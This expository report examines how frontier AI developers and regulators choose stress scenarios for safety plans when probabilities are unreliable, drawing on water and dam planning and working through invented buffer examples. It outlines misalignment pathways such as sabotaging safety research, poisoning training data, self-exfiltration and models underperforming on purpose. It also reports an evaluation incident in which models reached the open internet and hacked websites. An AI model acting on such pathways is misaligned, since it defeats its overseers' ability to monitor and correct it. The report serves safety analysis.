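# Choosing stress scenarios for AI safety plans when probabilities cannot be trusted

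## What stress scenarios are and why their probabilities are in doubt

A stress scenario is a specified set of conditions used to test whether a plan would still work. A water agency, for instance, may test its reservoir rules against a drought longer than any on record. The plans discussed here belong to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The conditions might be a sudden rise in what those models can do, or a safeguard that takes twice as long to install as its engineers expected. Nobody has reliable probabilities for such events, so it is hard to say which scenarios a plan should survive.

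### Safety plans

A safety plan is a developer's published set of commitments on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Companies use various names for it, such as safety framework, scaling policy or preparedness framework. Most plans center on a conditional promise, which Holden Karnofsky (2024) expresses as a formula: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment if it has to. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents this form as a way to prepare for fast and hard-to-predict changes in AI without slowing development more than necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI published early plans of this kind in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by the research organization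 METR that was updated in December 2025, lists twelve companies with a safety plan.

To fill in the X, a company starts from a threat model, a specific way an AI model could lead to serious harm. One common threat model is an AI model that helps someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. The company works out which abilities a model would need for that and sets a threshold there. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a second threshold usually follows. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the company has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training it.

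Engineers need time to build and test a safeguard, and the models may keep improving in the meantime. A plan can therefore identify the right danger and the right safeguard and still fail because the safeguard is not ready in time.

### Testing a plan, testing a model and making a forecast

Developers already test their models by trying to draw out everything a model can do and comparing the result with their thresholds. Such a test shows whether one model has a particular capability at one time. Testing the plan means supposing that a model gains that capability half a year earlier than the company expected, with the safeguard unfinished, and asking whether the company's commitments would still prevent the harm. A plan may be hopeless while the model is still below every threshold, since nobody has yet had to rely on the plan, and it may work as intended when a model does cross one.

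Unlike a forecast, which is a claim about what will probably happen and can turn out to be badly off, a stress scenario only has to be possible and to reveal something about the plan. The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge of the big dams on the Colorado River, used such scenarios in its *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). Its staff tested proposed operating rules for two huge reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, in 400 possible futures. The Bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how they assembled the set for the draft of that study. In about a quarter of the futures, the driest single year is drier than any since 1906. For dry spells of two to twenty years, half or more of the futures are worse than anything on record.

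The high share of dry futures reflects how the staff built the set of 400 and can't serve as a probability. They chose half of the set with an algorithm that looks for river flows as different as possible from those already included, so that few kinds of conditions would go untested. Before the last round of selection, they also used their judgement to remove 996 simulated sequences whose wet years they considered dubious.

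Such a test produces a finding about the plan. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), one of the proposed sets of rules is likely to let Lake Powell fall below an elevation of 3,500 feet if the river averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. (An acre-foot is the water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, roughly 1,230 cubic metres.) One can accept that finding without judging how likely the drought is. Still, the drought would be hard to dismiss as far-fetched, since the river averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year from 2012 to 2021.

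### Risk and deep uncertainty

With ordinary risk, we know how often an outcome occurs but not whether it will occur in a particular case. A life insurer, for example, can predict fairly accurately how many of its customers will die this year, but not which ones. According to *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, the economist Frank Knight in 1921 used "risk" only for the calculable part of what people do not know and called the rest "uncertainty".

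Walker and colleagues describe five levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. At the second, analysts can attach probabilities to the possible futures. At the third, they can only rank the futures by likelihood. At the fourth, they can list plausible futures but can't rank them, either because they lack the knowledge or because the decision-makers don't agree on a ranking. At the fifth, they know only that they don't know what the possible futures are.

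Deep uncertainty, roughly the last two levels, means that the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. "Model" here means an account of how the system works, often a computer simulation, not an AI model. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Wu, Eamen and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Beyond the traditional paradigm of water resources management*, and illustrate it with a project to choose the best mix of water sources for the Australian city of Adelaide. The public strongly objected to drinking treated wastewater and stormwater, so the planners restricted both to other uses, which changed the set of solutions they could choose from. For a safety plan, the equivalent dispute is about how many months of delay are worth accepting to avoid a given harm.

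People under deep uncertainty may still know a good deal. For example, hydrologists expect the Colorado River to get drier but don't know how much or how soon.

Planners can always come up with a probability, because anyone can state a degree of belief about anything, and some planners do work that way. The doubt is about how far to rely on that number. The Bureau of Reclamation points out that a risk percentage from a simulation can vary widely with the set of river flows that analysts feed in. If they can't agree on the right set, they have little reason to trust any particular percentage, let alone to conclude that it is low enough.

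### Why AI falls on the uncertain side

The first reason to doubt the probabilities is that the harms at issue, such as mass-casualty attacks, have too few past cases to provide a base rate. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, can build their risk estimates on records of how often components have failed. The Frontier Model Forum reports that estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and when developers do give numbers, they often get them by consulting experts.

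A longer record might not help much, because the systems keep changing and failure rates from one generation of models may be a poor guide to the next generation's. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Overall training error falls quite regularly as models grow, but the specific abilities they gain are much harder to predict, and some seem to appear suddenly. As an example, they cite OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Earlier models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for several years. Later models have scored far higher than o3.

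Safety plans must also account for people who intend harm. An attacker who finds one route closed will look for another, whereas a drought does not adapt to a reservoir's rules. Edward Quade, one of the older authors Walker and colleagues review, classed the strategic behaviour of other actors as an uncertainty that probabilities cannot capture.

Finally, experts disagree about how harm would happen as well as how likely it is. Kolt and colleagues observe that some scholars regard AI as an important product, others as a transformation of society with unprecedented risks. Someone who holds the first view will probably look for defects in a particular system. Kolt and colleagues themselves worry more about failures that spread between connected systems, and about loops in which AI models train or check other AI models. The companies' lists of threat models differ as well. In METR's survey,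 Meta's plan covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's adds manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Averaging the experts' probabilities does not settle this dispute, since they may be thinking of quite different chains of events.

Some probabilities are more uncertain than others. A company that has installed several safeguards has some idea of how long the next one will take. It has much less evidence about how large the next model's jump in capability will be, or whether the safeguard will stop a determined attacker.

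### How water planners met the problem first

Water engineers, like insurers, used to work out the odds of future events from a long enough record of past ones. They assumed stationarity, meaning that rivers vary from year to year within limits that stay the same, and engineers across the developed world sized dams and drains on that basis. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, argued that climate change had undermined the assumption and that planners should stop using it as their default. They put world spending on water infrastructure at over half a trillion dollars a year, and much of that infrastructure has to last for decades.

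An estimate based on past data can be too high for later years, as happened on the Colorado River. The Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) states that the compact that divided the river allotted 7.5 million acre-feet a year to each of its two basins. The negotiators relied on an estimated average inflow of about 18 million acre-feet a year, based on the years 1906 to 1921. From 2000 to 2024, the average was 12.9 million.

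Using newer data does not fully solve the problem, because planners still have to choose which years to include. The Bureau of Reclamation estimates natural flow, which leaves out the effects of human water use, at Lees Ferry, just below Lake Powell. Its average is 14.6 million acre-feet per year for 1906–2024, 13.0 million for 1988–2024 and 12.4 million for 2000–2024. Each average comes from sound measurements, and a planner who needs one number for the next twenty years could defend any of them. The Bureau says its earlier probabilistic projections "did not convey the actual risks facing the system" and contributed to too little protection against the drought.

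River planners have more than a century of measurements and a simulation that most parties accept. AI developers have neither, so methods from water planning may need some adjustment for AI safety plans.

### Three ways to choose, and an example

Water and climate planners have used three main approaches.

- Worst-case testing judges a plan by how it does in the most damaging scenario admitted to the test.
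- Probability weighting judges a plan by its average result, counting each scenario according to how likely people think it is.
- Vulnerability discovery runs a plan through many conditions to find those in which it fails, and only then asks how likely they are.

Planners who distrust their probabilities often want a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of scenarios, even if it isn't the best plan in any of them. The Bureau of Reclamation measures robustness as the share of futures in which a plan meets a set goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Someone has to decide what counts as acceptable and how wide the range should be.

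A small example with invented numbers makes the approaches easier to compare. A lab measures its models' capability in points on a test, and it must install a safeguard before they reach the danger level, where serious harm becomes possible. Installation takes months, so the lab sets a trigger, which is an observable result that sets off a committed action. Here the trigger is a score below the danger level, and the action is starting installation. The buffer is the difference in capability between the trigger and the danger level. Dam operators also use buffers. In the Bureau of Reclamation study, an elevation of 3,500 feet at Lake Powell serves as a buffer above 3,490 feet, below which Glen Canyon Dam cannot generate power.

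The lab's models go on improving during installation, so the plan holds only if

buffer ≥ (growth per month × months to install) + any jump

where a jump is a rise in capability much larger or faster than the recent trend. There are four scenarios.

| Scenario | Growth per month | Months to install | Jump | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Fast | 5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
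| Slow installation | 5 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Jump | 5 | 4 | 35 | 55 |

The lab is considering buffers of 15, 30 and 60 points. In the fast scenario, a 15-point buffer lasts three months, but the safeguard takes four months to install, so the plan fails. A 30-point buffer lasts six months, which is enough for a four-month installation but not an eight-month one. In the jump scenario, the 35-point jump alone exceeds a 30-point buffer. A 60-point buffer has 25 points left after the jump, which last five months, one month longer than the installation takes.

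A wide buffer makes the lab act, and accept delay, while its models are still far from dangerous. A plan's loss in each scenario is 0.1 for each point of buffer, whether or not the danger ever arrives, plus 20 if the plan fails, however late the safeguard is. This treats one failure as being as bad as the delay from 200 points of buffer, a value judgement that another lab or a regulator might well reject.

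| Plan | Steady | Fast | Slow installation | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-point buffer | 1.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 30-point buffer | 3 | 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 60-point buffer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The table leaves out how likely each scenario is. It also simplifies by using the same loss from delay in every column. In reality, a 60-point buffer would set off the trigger thirty months before the danger level is reached under steady growth, but only twelve months before under fast growth.

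## How developers and governments choose scenarios today

The lab in the example started with four scenarios, but a real developer has to come up with its own. Most published safety plans explain only part of how the company does this. Developers currently choose mostly which hazards to plan for. Their plans name threat models and safeguards but seldom describe conditions that could make the response fail.

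### Anthropic's criteria

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers AI systems that significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers systems that could replace the few world-leading specialists who can develop new ones. The third threshold concerns AI systems with access to sensitive assets that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth concerns systems that automate research, which for now means research on AI.

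Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must state its "criteria for determining which catastrophic risks" it assesses. Anthropic's policy sets four threats as a minimum and lets the company choose the criteria.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists its selection criteria in an appendix. The main criterion is that a threat combines high potential damage with high likelihood. A footnote ties this to expected damages, which are the probability of each harm times its size, summed over all harms. Anthropic's staff sometimes estimate this roughly and otherwise reason about it informally. AI must also add to the danger beyond what other technologies already contribute. The company also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and how much warning it would get, since the case for prevention is stronger when a threat comes without warning.

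Kinds of attack that have historically been rare or not very damaging also rank lower, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Biological attacks with mass casualties have been rare, so that threat is presumably included because AI is expected to change that.

On paper this is probability weighting, although Anthropic applies it to the list of threats and not to the plan. In practice, the company lacks a settled likelihood to multiply by the damage for some of its largest threats. In its August report, Anthropic wrote of automated research that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" (quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). It adds only that impacts of this size are at least plausible once AI can do nearly everything humans do in research. In February it called the threat of new biological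 and chemical weapons "inherently uncertain". Both threats are on the list anyway, so the size of the damage and a judgement of plausibility seem to have been enough to include them, which is closer to worst-case reasoning.

For sabotage, the February report partly avoids the need for the missing probability by using a ratio. Suppose a global catastrophe has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, and sabotage by AI models raises that probability by half. The sabotage then adds 0.5*pH* to the original expected harm of *pH*. Anthropic can therefore rank sabotage close to the catastrophe without knowing *p*.

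Anthropic still has to judge how likely the sabotage is, and it describes two cases. If models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people closely review their output, Anthropic considers such an impact very unlikely. If models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with little oversight, it considers the impact highly plausible. These cases come closer to a stress scenario than most of the plans' contents because they identify the conditions under which the threat becomes serious. A company could then ask how much oversight it would have to lose before its safeguards stopped working.

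### Which attackers count

The policy also contains an explicit worst case. Once AI can automate research, the policy recommends security against the "strongest plausible threat actors" outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. The recommendation covers malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the company's chief executive. How much security this requires depends on the meaning of "plausible", which the policy doesn't define, though it suggests the second-highest of RAND's five security levels as a rough standard.

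These words appear in a column of recommendations for the whole industry. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic has listed its own plans separately, and it writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. For automated research, Anthropic promises measures including ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but it does not guarantee how safe the result will be.

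Anthropic built the protections it described in February for less formidable attackers, and explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. It had widened the exclusion of insiders in May 2025. It reasoned that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people with unguarded access to a model, and that they were more likely to get this access through a jailbreak (prompting a model in a way that bypasses its safeguards) than through theft. It also reasoned that insiders added little to the risk because few employees could steal a model.

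That argument is reasonable for the weapons threat, but it doesn't carry over to automated research, where the industry column covers the same attackers that were left out in February. The automated research threshold is also no longer hypothetical. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November filing in which Anthropic determined, based on what it expects from future models, that it had met the threshold.

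A developer can also change which scenarios count by rewording a threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the threshold had covered AI systems that could "significantly help" and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and that current models do not meet the new version. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat model of concern more closely. Mowshowitz finds substitution reasonable as the main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. For example, a model that makes a team with its own expert much faster might not meet the new threshold.

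### Scenarios about competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's policy pairs scenarios with commitments, although the scenarios concern competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that passes the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, delaying if it must. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay.

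The appendix has no entry for a close race against competitors with weak safeguards. Yet Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations, and writes that the situation "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". Its preparation is mostly procedural. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others, it must publish an analysis of the competition. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic also says that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Someone testing the plan against a close race could work out which approvals the company would need, but not whether it would stop.

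### Eight pathways to sabotage

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* goes into the most detail on misalignment. It considers eight pathways, which the LessWrong forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* groups in pairs. A model could deliberately do poor safety research, either by holding back effort in general or by undermining particular projects. It could help a future misaligned model through hidden flaws in code or poisoned training data. It could escape to outside computers or run unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also interfere with another AI developer's work or a major government's decisions.

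As the post explains, Anthropic then divides the total expected harm from misalignment as follows:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately

It splits the first term by type of misalignment, depending on whether the company already has reason to think it exists and whether it would appear across many kinds of input or only in particular contexts. For each type,

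risk = probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

This is set up as probability weighting, but most of the entries are words rather than numbers. For unknown misalignment that would appear across many kinds of input, the post's breakdown gives a "very low" probability and a "somewhat low" share that gets past the safeguards, but no level of harm. Readers can't multiply these, and two readers who accept every entry could still disagree about the total. The formula is useful mainly for showing which judgements the conclusion depends on.

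The term for other pathways is the weak point. Anthropic defends it under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". The post's author takes Anthropic to be saying, in effect, that its staff tried hard to think of pathways and these were the best they could come up with, and finds this unsatisfying.

Mowshowitz's sharper objection is to treating the eight pathways as representative of everything else that could go wrong. The argument comes from machine learning, where researchers test a model on examples kept out of its training, because good results on the training examples are weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Anthropic knew the eight pathways when it designed its safeguards, so success against them is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a ninth, unless they happen to work more generally. Mowshowitz still considers the pathways useful and even necessary.

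### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework selects only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Plausible" means that OpenAI can identify how the capability would cause the harm. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Net new" excludes what people could already do without frontier AI, using tools from around 2021. The last condition excludes harms that build up slowly enough for society to correct them.

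Three categories passed: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Several others became research categories, which OpenAI studies without applying the full set of thresholds and safeguards. These include models underperforming on purpose, copying themselves and undermining their safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion, which the first version had tracked, and said it would handle the risk through other policies.

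Of the five conditions, only plausibility concerns how likely the harm is, so the others don't rely on a probability nobody trusts. The measurability condition is harder to defend as a way of choosing scenarios. It makes sense for a threshold, since a company can't act on a test score it can't obtain. But a stress scenario only requires someone to suppose that the capability exists. Staff who can't measure whether a model is hiding its abilities have a good reason to test how well the plan would work if it were.

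Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes in February that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that a model had crossed the company's threshold for automated research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it decided to write a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

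In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works backwards to the minimum capabilities a model would need. Those become its "critical capability levels", at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The assumption of no safeguards is pessimistic, but the method sets no threshold for paths that the company's staff have not foreseen.

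All three companies choose scenarios that involve severe harm and a believable route to it, yet their lists differ. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models and monitors them through other work. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but he finds the omission odd.

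### What the rules require

Companies wrote their frameworks first, and lawmakers built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This may partly explain why the rules cover so many of the same hazards.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers the most guidance on how to look for scenarios. Signing is voluntary and is one way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. The chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, using information about the model, similar models and past incidents.

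The Code prescribes some of the hazards and much of the method, but leaves the choice of scenarios to developers. Signatories develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk they identify, and decide how many to develop and in how much detail. They then use these scenarios to model the risk, with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm in numbers or in words.

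The Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. In the example lab, these would all be reasons for a wider buffer, but the Code doesn't specify how much wider. One developer with a 30-point buffer and another with a 60-point buffer could both claim to have a suitable margin, and a regulator would have to look at their scenarios to see which claim was better.

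California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk but does not specify which scenarios developers should use or how to find them. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model does so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess these risks and reduce them.

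New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Like the California law, they rely on frameworks that developers write, so the companies choose the scenarios.

The table sorts the documents by the three approaches. Most of them mix approaches without saying so.

| Document | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Nearest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Four threat models | Criteria for adding more; most stress scenarios | Probability weighting for the list, worst case for attackers |
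| OpenAI's framework | Five conditions, three tracked categories | Conditions under which the response could fail | Worst case, within what staff can measure |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Working back from harm to capability | Which paths are foreseeable | Worst case, within what staff can foresee |
| EU Code of Practice | Four risks and the steps for assessing them | Number and content of scenarios; size of the margin | Probability weighting, plus a margin |
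| SB 53 | Kinds and size of catastrophe | Method and scenarios | None in particular |
| RAISE Act, SB 315 | Duty to publish a framework | Method and scenarios | None in particular |

Vulnerability discovery is missing from the last column. None of these documents requires a search for the combinations of growth rates, installation times and staff errors that would defeat the plan as a whole. Developers do search for weaknesses in individual safeguards, which can show that a filter fails. Anthropic, for instance, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks and wants its own staff to become better at finding them than all those outsiders combined.

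### One hazard at a time

Because the plans are organised by hazard, they tend to assess each hazard separately. Anthropic analyses the remaining risk for each threat model before it gives an overall rating. The EU Code calls for scenarios for each identified risk, although an appendix also directs developers to consider whether one risk could trigger others. SB 53 is based on the damage from a single incident, so it is poorly suited to many smaller failures that add up. Failures that spread between connected systems, which worry Kolt and colleagues, are hard to place under any one hazard.

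The example lab's four scenarios used two growth rates, two installation times and two sizes of jump, which make eight possible combinations. The 60-point buffer passed all four scenarios in the table and would pass three of the other four combinations. It fails if fast growth, slow installation and the jump come together, because the lab then needs 5 × 8 + 35 = 75 points. The lab had considered each of these difficulties but not all three together, so it would have approved the plan.

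Planners also cannot assume that such a combination is too unlikely to matter. Multiplying the three small probabilities gives the probability of the combination only if the events are independent, and they may not be. For example, a jump in capability could delay the safeguard if the engineers had designed it for a weaker model and had to start again.

Some real incidents also don't fit neatly into one category. According to Mowshowitz, an evaluation at Anthropic gave AI models unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. An error in setting up the test, a capable model and a gap in monitoring all contributed. The harm was far from catastrophic, but Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from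 "very low" to "low". Its analysis did not cover cyber risks directly.

In a more mundane example, Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors, Constantin reports. Listing more hazards would not have caught this, because the weapons threat was already on the list. In August, Anthropic raised its February assessment of the weapons risk from "very low" to "low".

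A further problem is that a plan that tests only for deliberate sabotage could miss failures where the model's intent is unclear or absent. In February, Anthropic's account of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By August, as Mowshowitz reads it, the scenario excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz points to a series of failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the damage was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. If a model corrupts safety research while trying to finish some other task, the research is as unreliable as if the model had intended it.

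Developers have a serious reason for keeping their lists short. Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards and analysis than spreading its staff across many, and that those safeguards often work partly against other risks. Specialists in biological weapons and computer security are scarce, and a company that covered fifty hazards thinly might be less safe than one that dealt properly with four. The argument is strongest for building safeguards. The internet-access incident is evidence against relying on those safeguards to protect against other risks, though it is only one case.

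A team that considers only a few hazards can still test each one under many conditions. Eight pathways make 28 pairs, too many to analyze in detail for every report. But the team could quickly check what happens to each pathway when monitoring is down, a safeguard is late, or a model is more capable than the tests suggested. Each condition can be present or absent, so there are eight combinations per pathway and 64 in all. The Bureau of Reclamation's staff tested their proposed rules against 400 futures, but they had a computer model of the river.

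## Testing against the worst case

A team that can't check every combination of conditions might check only the most damaging one. A plan that survives the worst conditions will usually survive milder ones too. For this test, the team needs a list of scenarios and an estimate of the loss in each, but no probabilities.

### Why irreversible harm favours caution

The argument for worst-case testing is strongest when a failure cannot be undone and nobody knows the odds. Companies normally learn from failures and change their plans, but that doesn't help much if the first failure kills millions of people. A company might reasonably accept the danger if it knew the odds were tiny, but it can't show that they are when the odds are unknown. An unnecessary delay is also a loss, but the company can usually recover from it. This reasoning is a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people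 should guard against serious or irreversible harm without waiting for proof that it will happen.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe the choice governments face over a proposed treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A government that signs can formally withdraw later, but one that doesn't sign can join later only if the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent hasn't already happened.

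Another reason to test against the worst case is that attackers, unlike natural hazards, adapt to a plan, so the worst case within their reach may also be one of the likelier ones. The mathematician John von Neumann first proposed the rule behind worst-case testing for games against an intelligent opponent, and the statistician Abraham Wald extended it to decisions where the uncertainty comes only from nature.

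### Maximin and minimax regret

Wald's rule is called maximin because it maximises the minimum payoff. With losses instead of payoffs, it minimises the largest loss. If *L*(*a*, *s*) is the loss from plan *a* in scenario *s*, the rule is

choose the plan *a* with the smallest value of max over *s* of *L*(*a*, *s*)

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule in 1951, based on regret. Regret is the gap between a plan's result in a scenario and the best result any available plan would have had there:

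*R*(*a*, *s*) = *L*(*a*, *s*) − min over *b* of *L*(*b*, *s*)

where *b* runs over all the available plans. Savage's rule, minimax regret, is then

choose the plan *a* with the smallest value of max over *s* of *R*(*a*, *s*)

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues class maximin and minimax regret as rules that judge a plan only by its worst scenario. Maximin uses the plan's loss, while minimax regret compares that loss with what another plan would have achieved. If a flood ruins every plan equally, the loss is large but there is no regret.

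For the example lab, with its buffers of 15, 30 and 60 points, the calculation is as follows.

| Plan | Largest loss | Regret: steady | Regret: fast | Regret: slow installation | Regret: jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-point buffer | 21.5 | 0 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| 30-point buffer | 23 | 1.5 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 60-point buffer | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

Maximin and minimax regret both rank the 60-point buffer first, but only minimax regret ranks the 30-point buffer second. Maximin places the 15-point buffer above it, even though the 30-point buffer survives one more scenario, because both fail in at least one scenario and the 15-point buffer leads to a smaller loss when it fails.

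### The probable maximum flood

Dam engineers have the longest experience with this kind of test. If a dam's failure would threaten the public, US engineers generally design it to withstand the probable maximum flood. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's guidelines, *Determination of the Probable Maximum Flood* (2001), define this as the flood expected from the most severe combination of weather and ground conditions "reasonably possible" in a river basin. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1165-2-1* (1999) prescribes it for structures "where failure cannot be tolerated".

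The calculation starts with the probable maximum precipitation, which is in theory the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and length of time. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), meteorologists estimate it from a catalogue of extreme storms. For many of these storms, the rainfall figures come from surveys of containers that people had left outside. The 780 millimetres of rain that fell in four and a half hours at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942 were measured with a mason jar.

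Meteorologists then judge which of the storms could have happened over the basin they are studying, and move them there on paper. They also scale each storm up to the wettest air the location could supply:

adjusted rainfall = observed rainfall × (maximum water vapour ÷ water vapour in the actual storm)

In an invented example, a storm dropped 300 millimetres of rain from air that held 50 millimetres of water. If the wettest air at that location holds 65 millimetres, the adjusted rainfall is 390 millimetres. Estimates for mountains need a further correction.

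Next, engineers calculate the flood that the rain would cause. They assume that the soil is already saturated and absorbs water only at its minimum rate, and they allow for snowmelt and the water already in the river. They use a model of the basin to estimate the hourly flow into the reservoir. They then calculate how high the water would rise behind the dam, given how much the reservoir can hold and its outlets can release.

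Even this worst case is deliberately limited. The Commission's guidelines are meant to avoid "compounding of conservatism", which means piling one pessimistic assumption on another until the result is no longer reasonable. Their standard calculation also leaves out the failure of upstream dams, one of the more obvious ways for a flood to get worse, although owners are free to consider it.

The National Academies study found no compelling case that rainfall has an upper limit, and storms have exceeded past estimates of one. The estimates also depend heavily on where else on the map meteorologists are willing to move a past storm. The study reports that several eastern states' studies came out 20 to 60 percent below the latest federal figures, largely because the states' consultants limited where they would move a few crucial storms, above all the one at Smethport.

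An estimate doesn't have to be a true maximum to be useful. The committee credits the method with reducing flood danger at American dams and power plants, and considers the scaling for moisture a plausible safety factor with weak scientific support. It still recommends redefining the maximum as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year. It very roughly puts the chance of rain exceeding the current estimates at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. The country has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people, and if all of them were built to the 1-in-10,000 level, about two would fail catastrophically each year. The committee thinks the public would probably not accept that. It wants federal and state agencies to agree on a probability, so a field that started from a physical limit now needs a probability to define its worst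 case.

### High seas and national emergencies

Sea-level planners have no agreed maximum either. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the likely rise by 2100 under very high emissions at 0.63 to 1.01 metres, but could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets will behave. Planners use such high-end scenarios for defences that have to last a century. For the Thames estuary, they considered a rise of up to 2.7 metres. This let them check that their early choices would leave room to respond, without proposing to build for that height at once.

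The British government's National Risk Register, the public version of an internal security assessment, describes emergencies as "reasonable worst-case scenarios". The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines these as the worst plausible form of each risk once highly unlikely variations are set aside. Under internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible". Under the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), officials write the scenario first, then estimate how likely it is within five years and how it would affect people's health. They use likelihood twice, informally when they discard variations and explicitly when they rate the one they kept.

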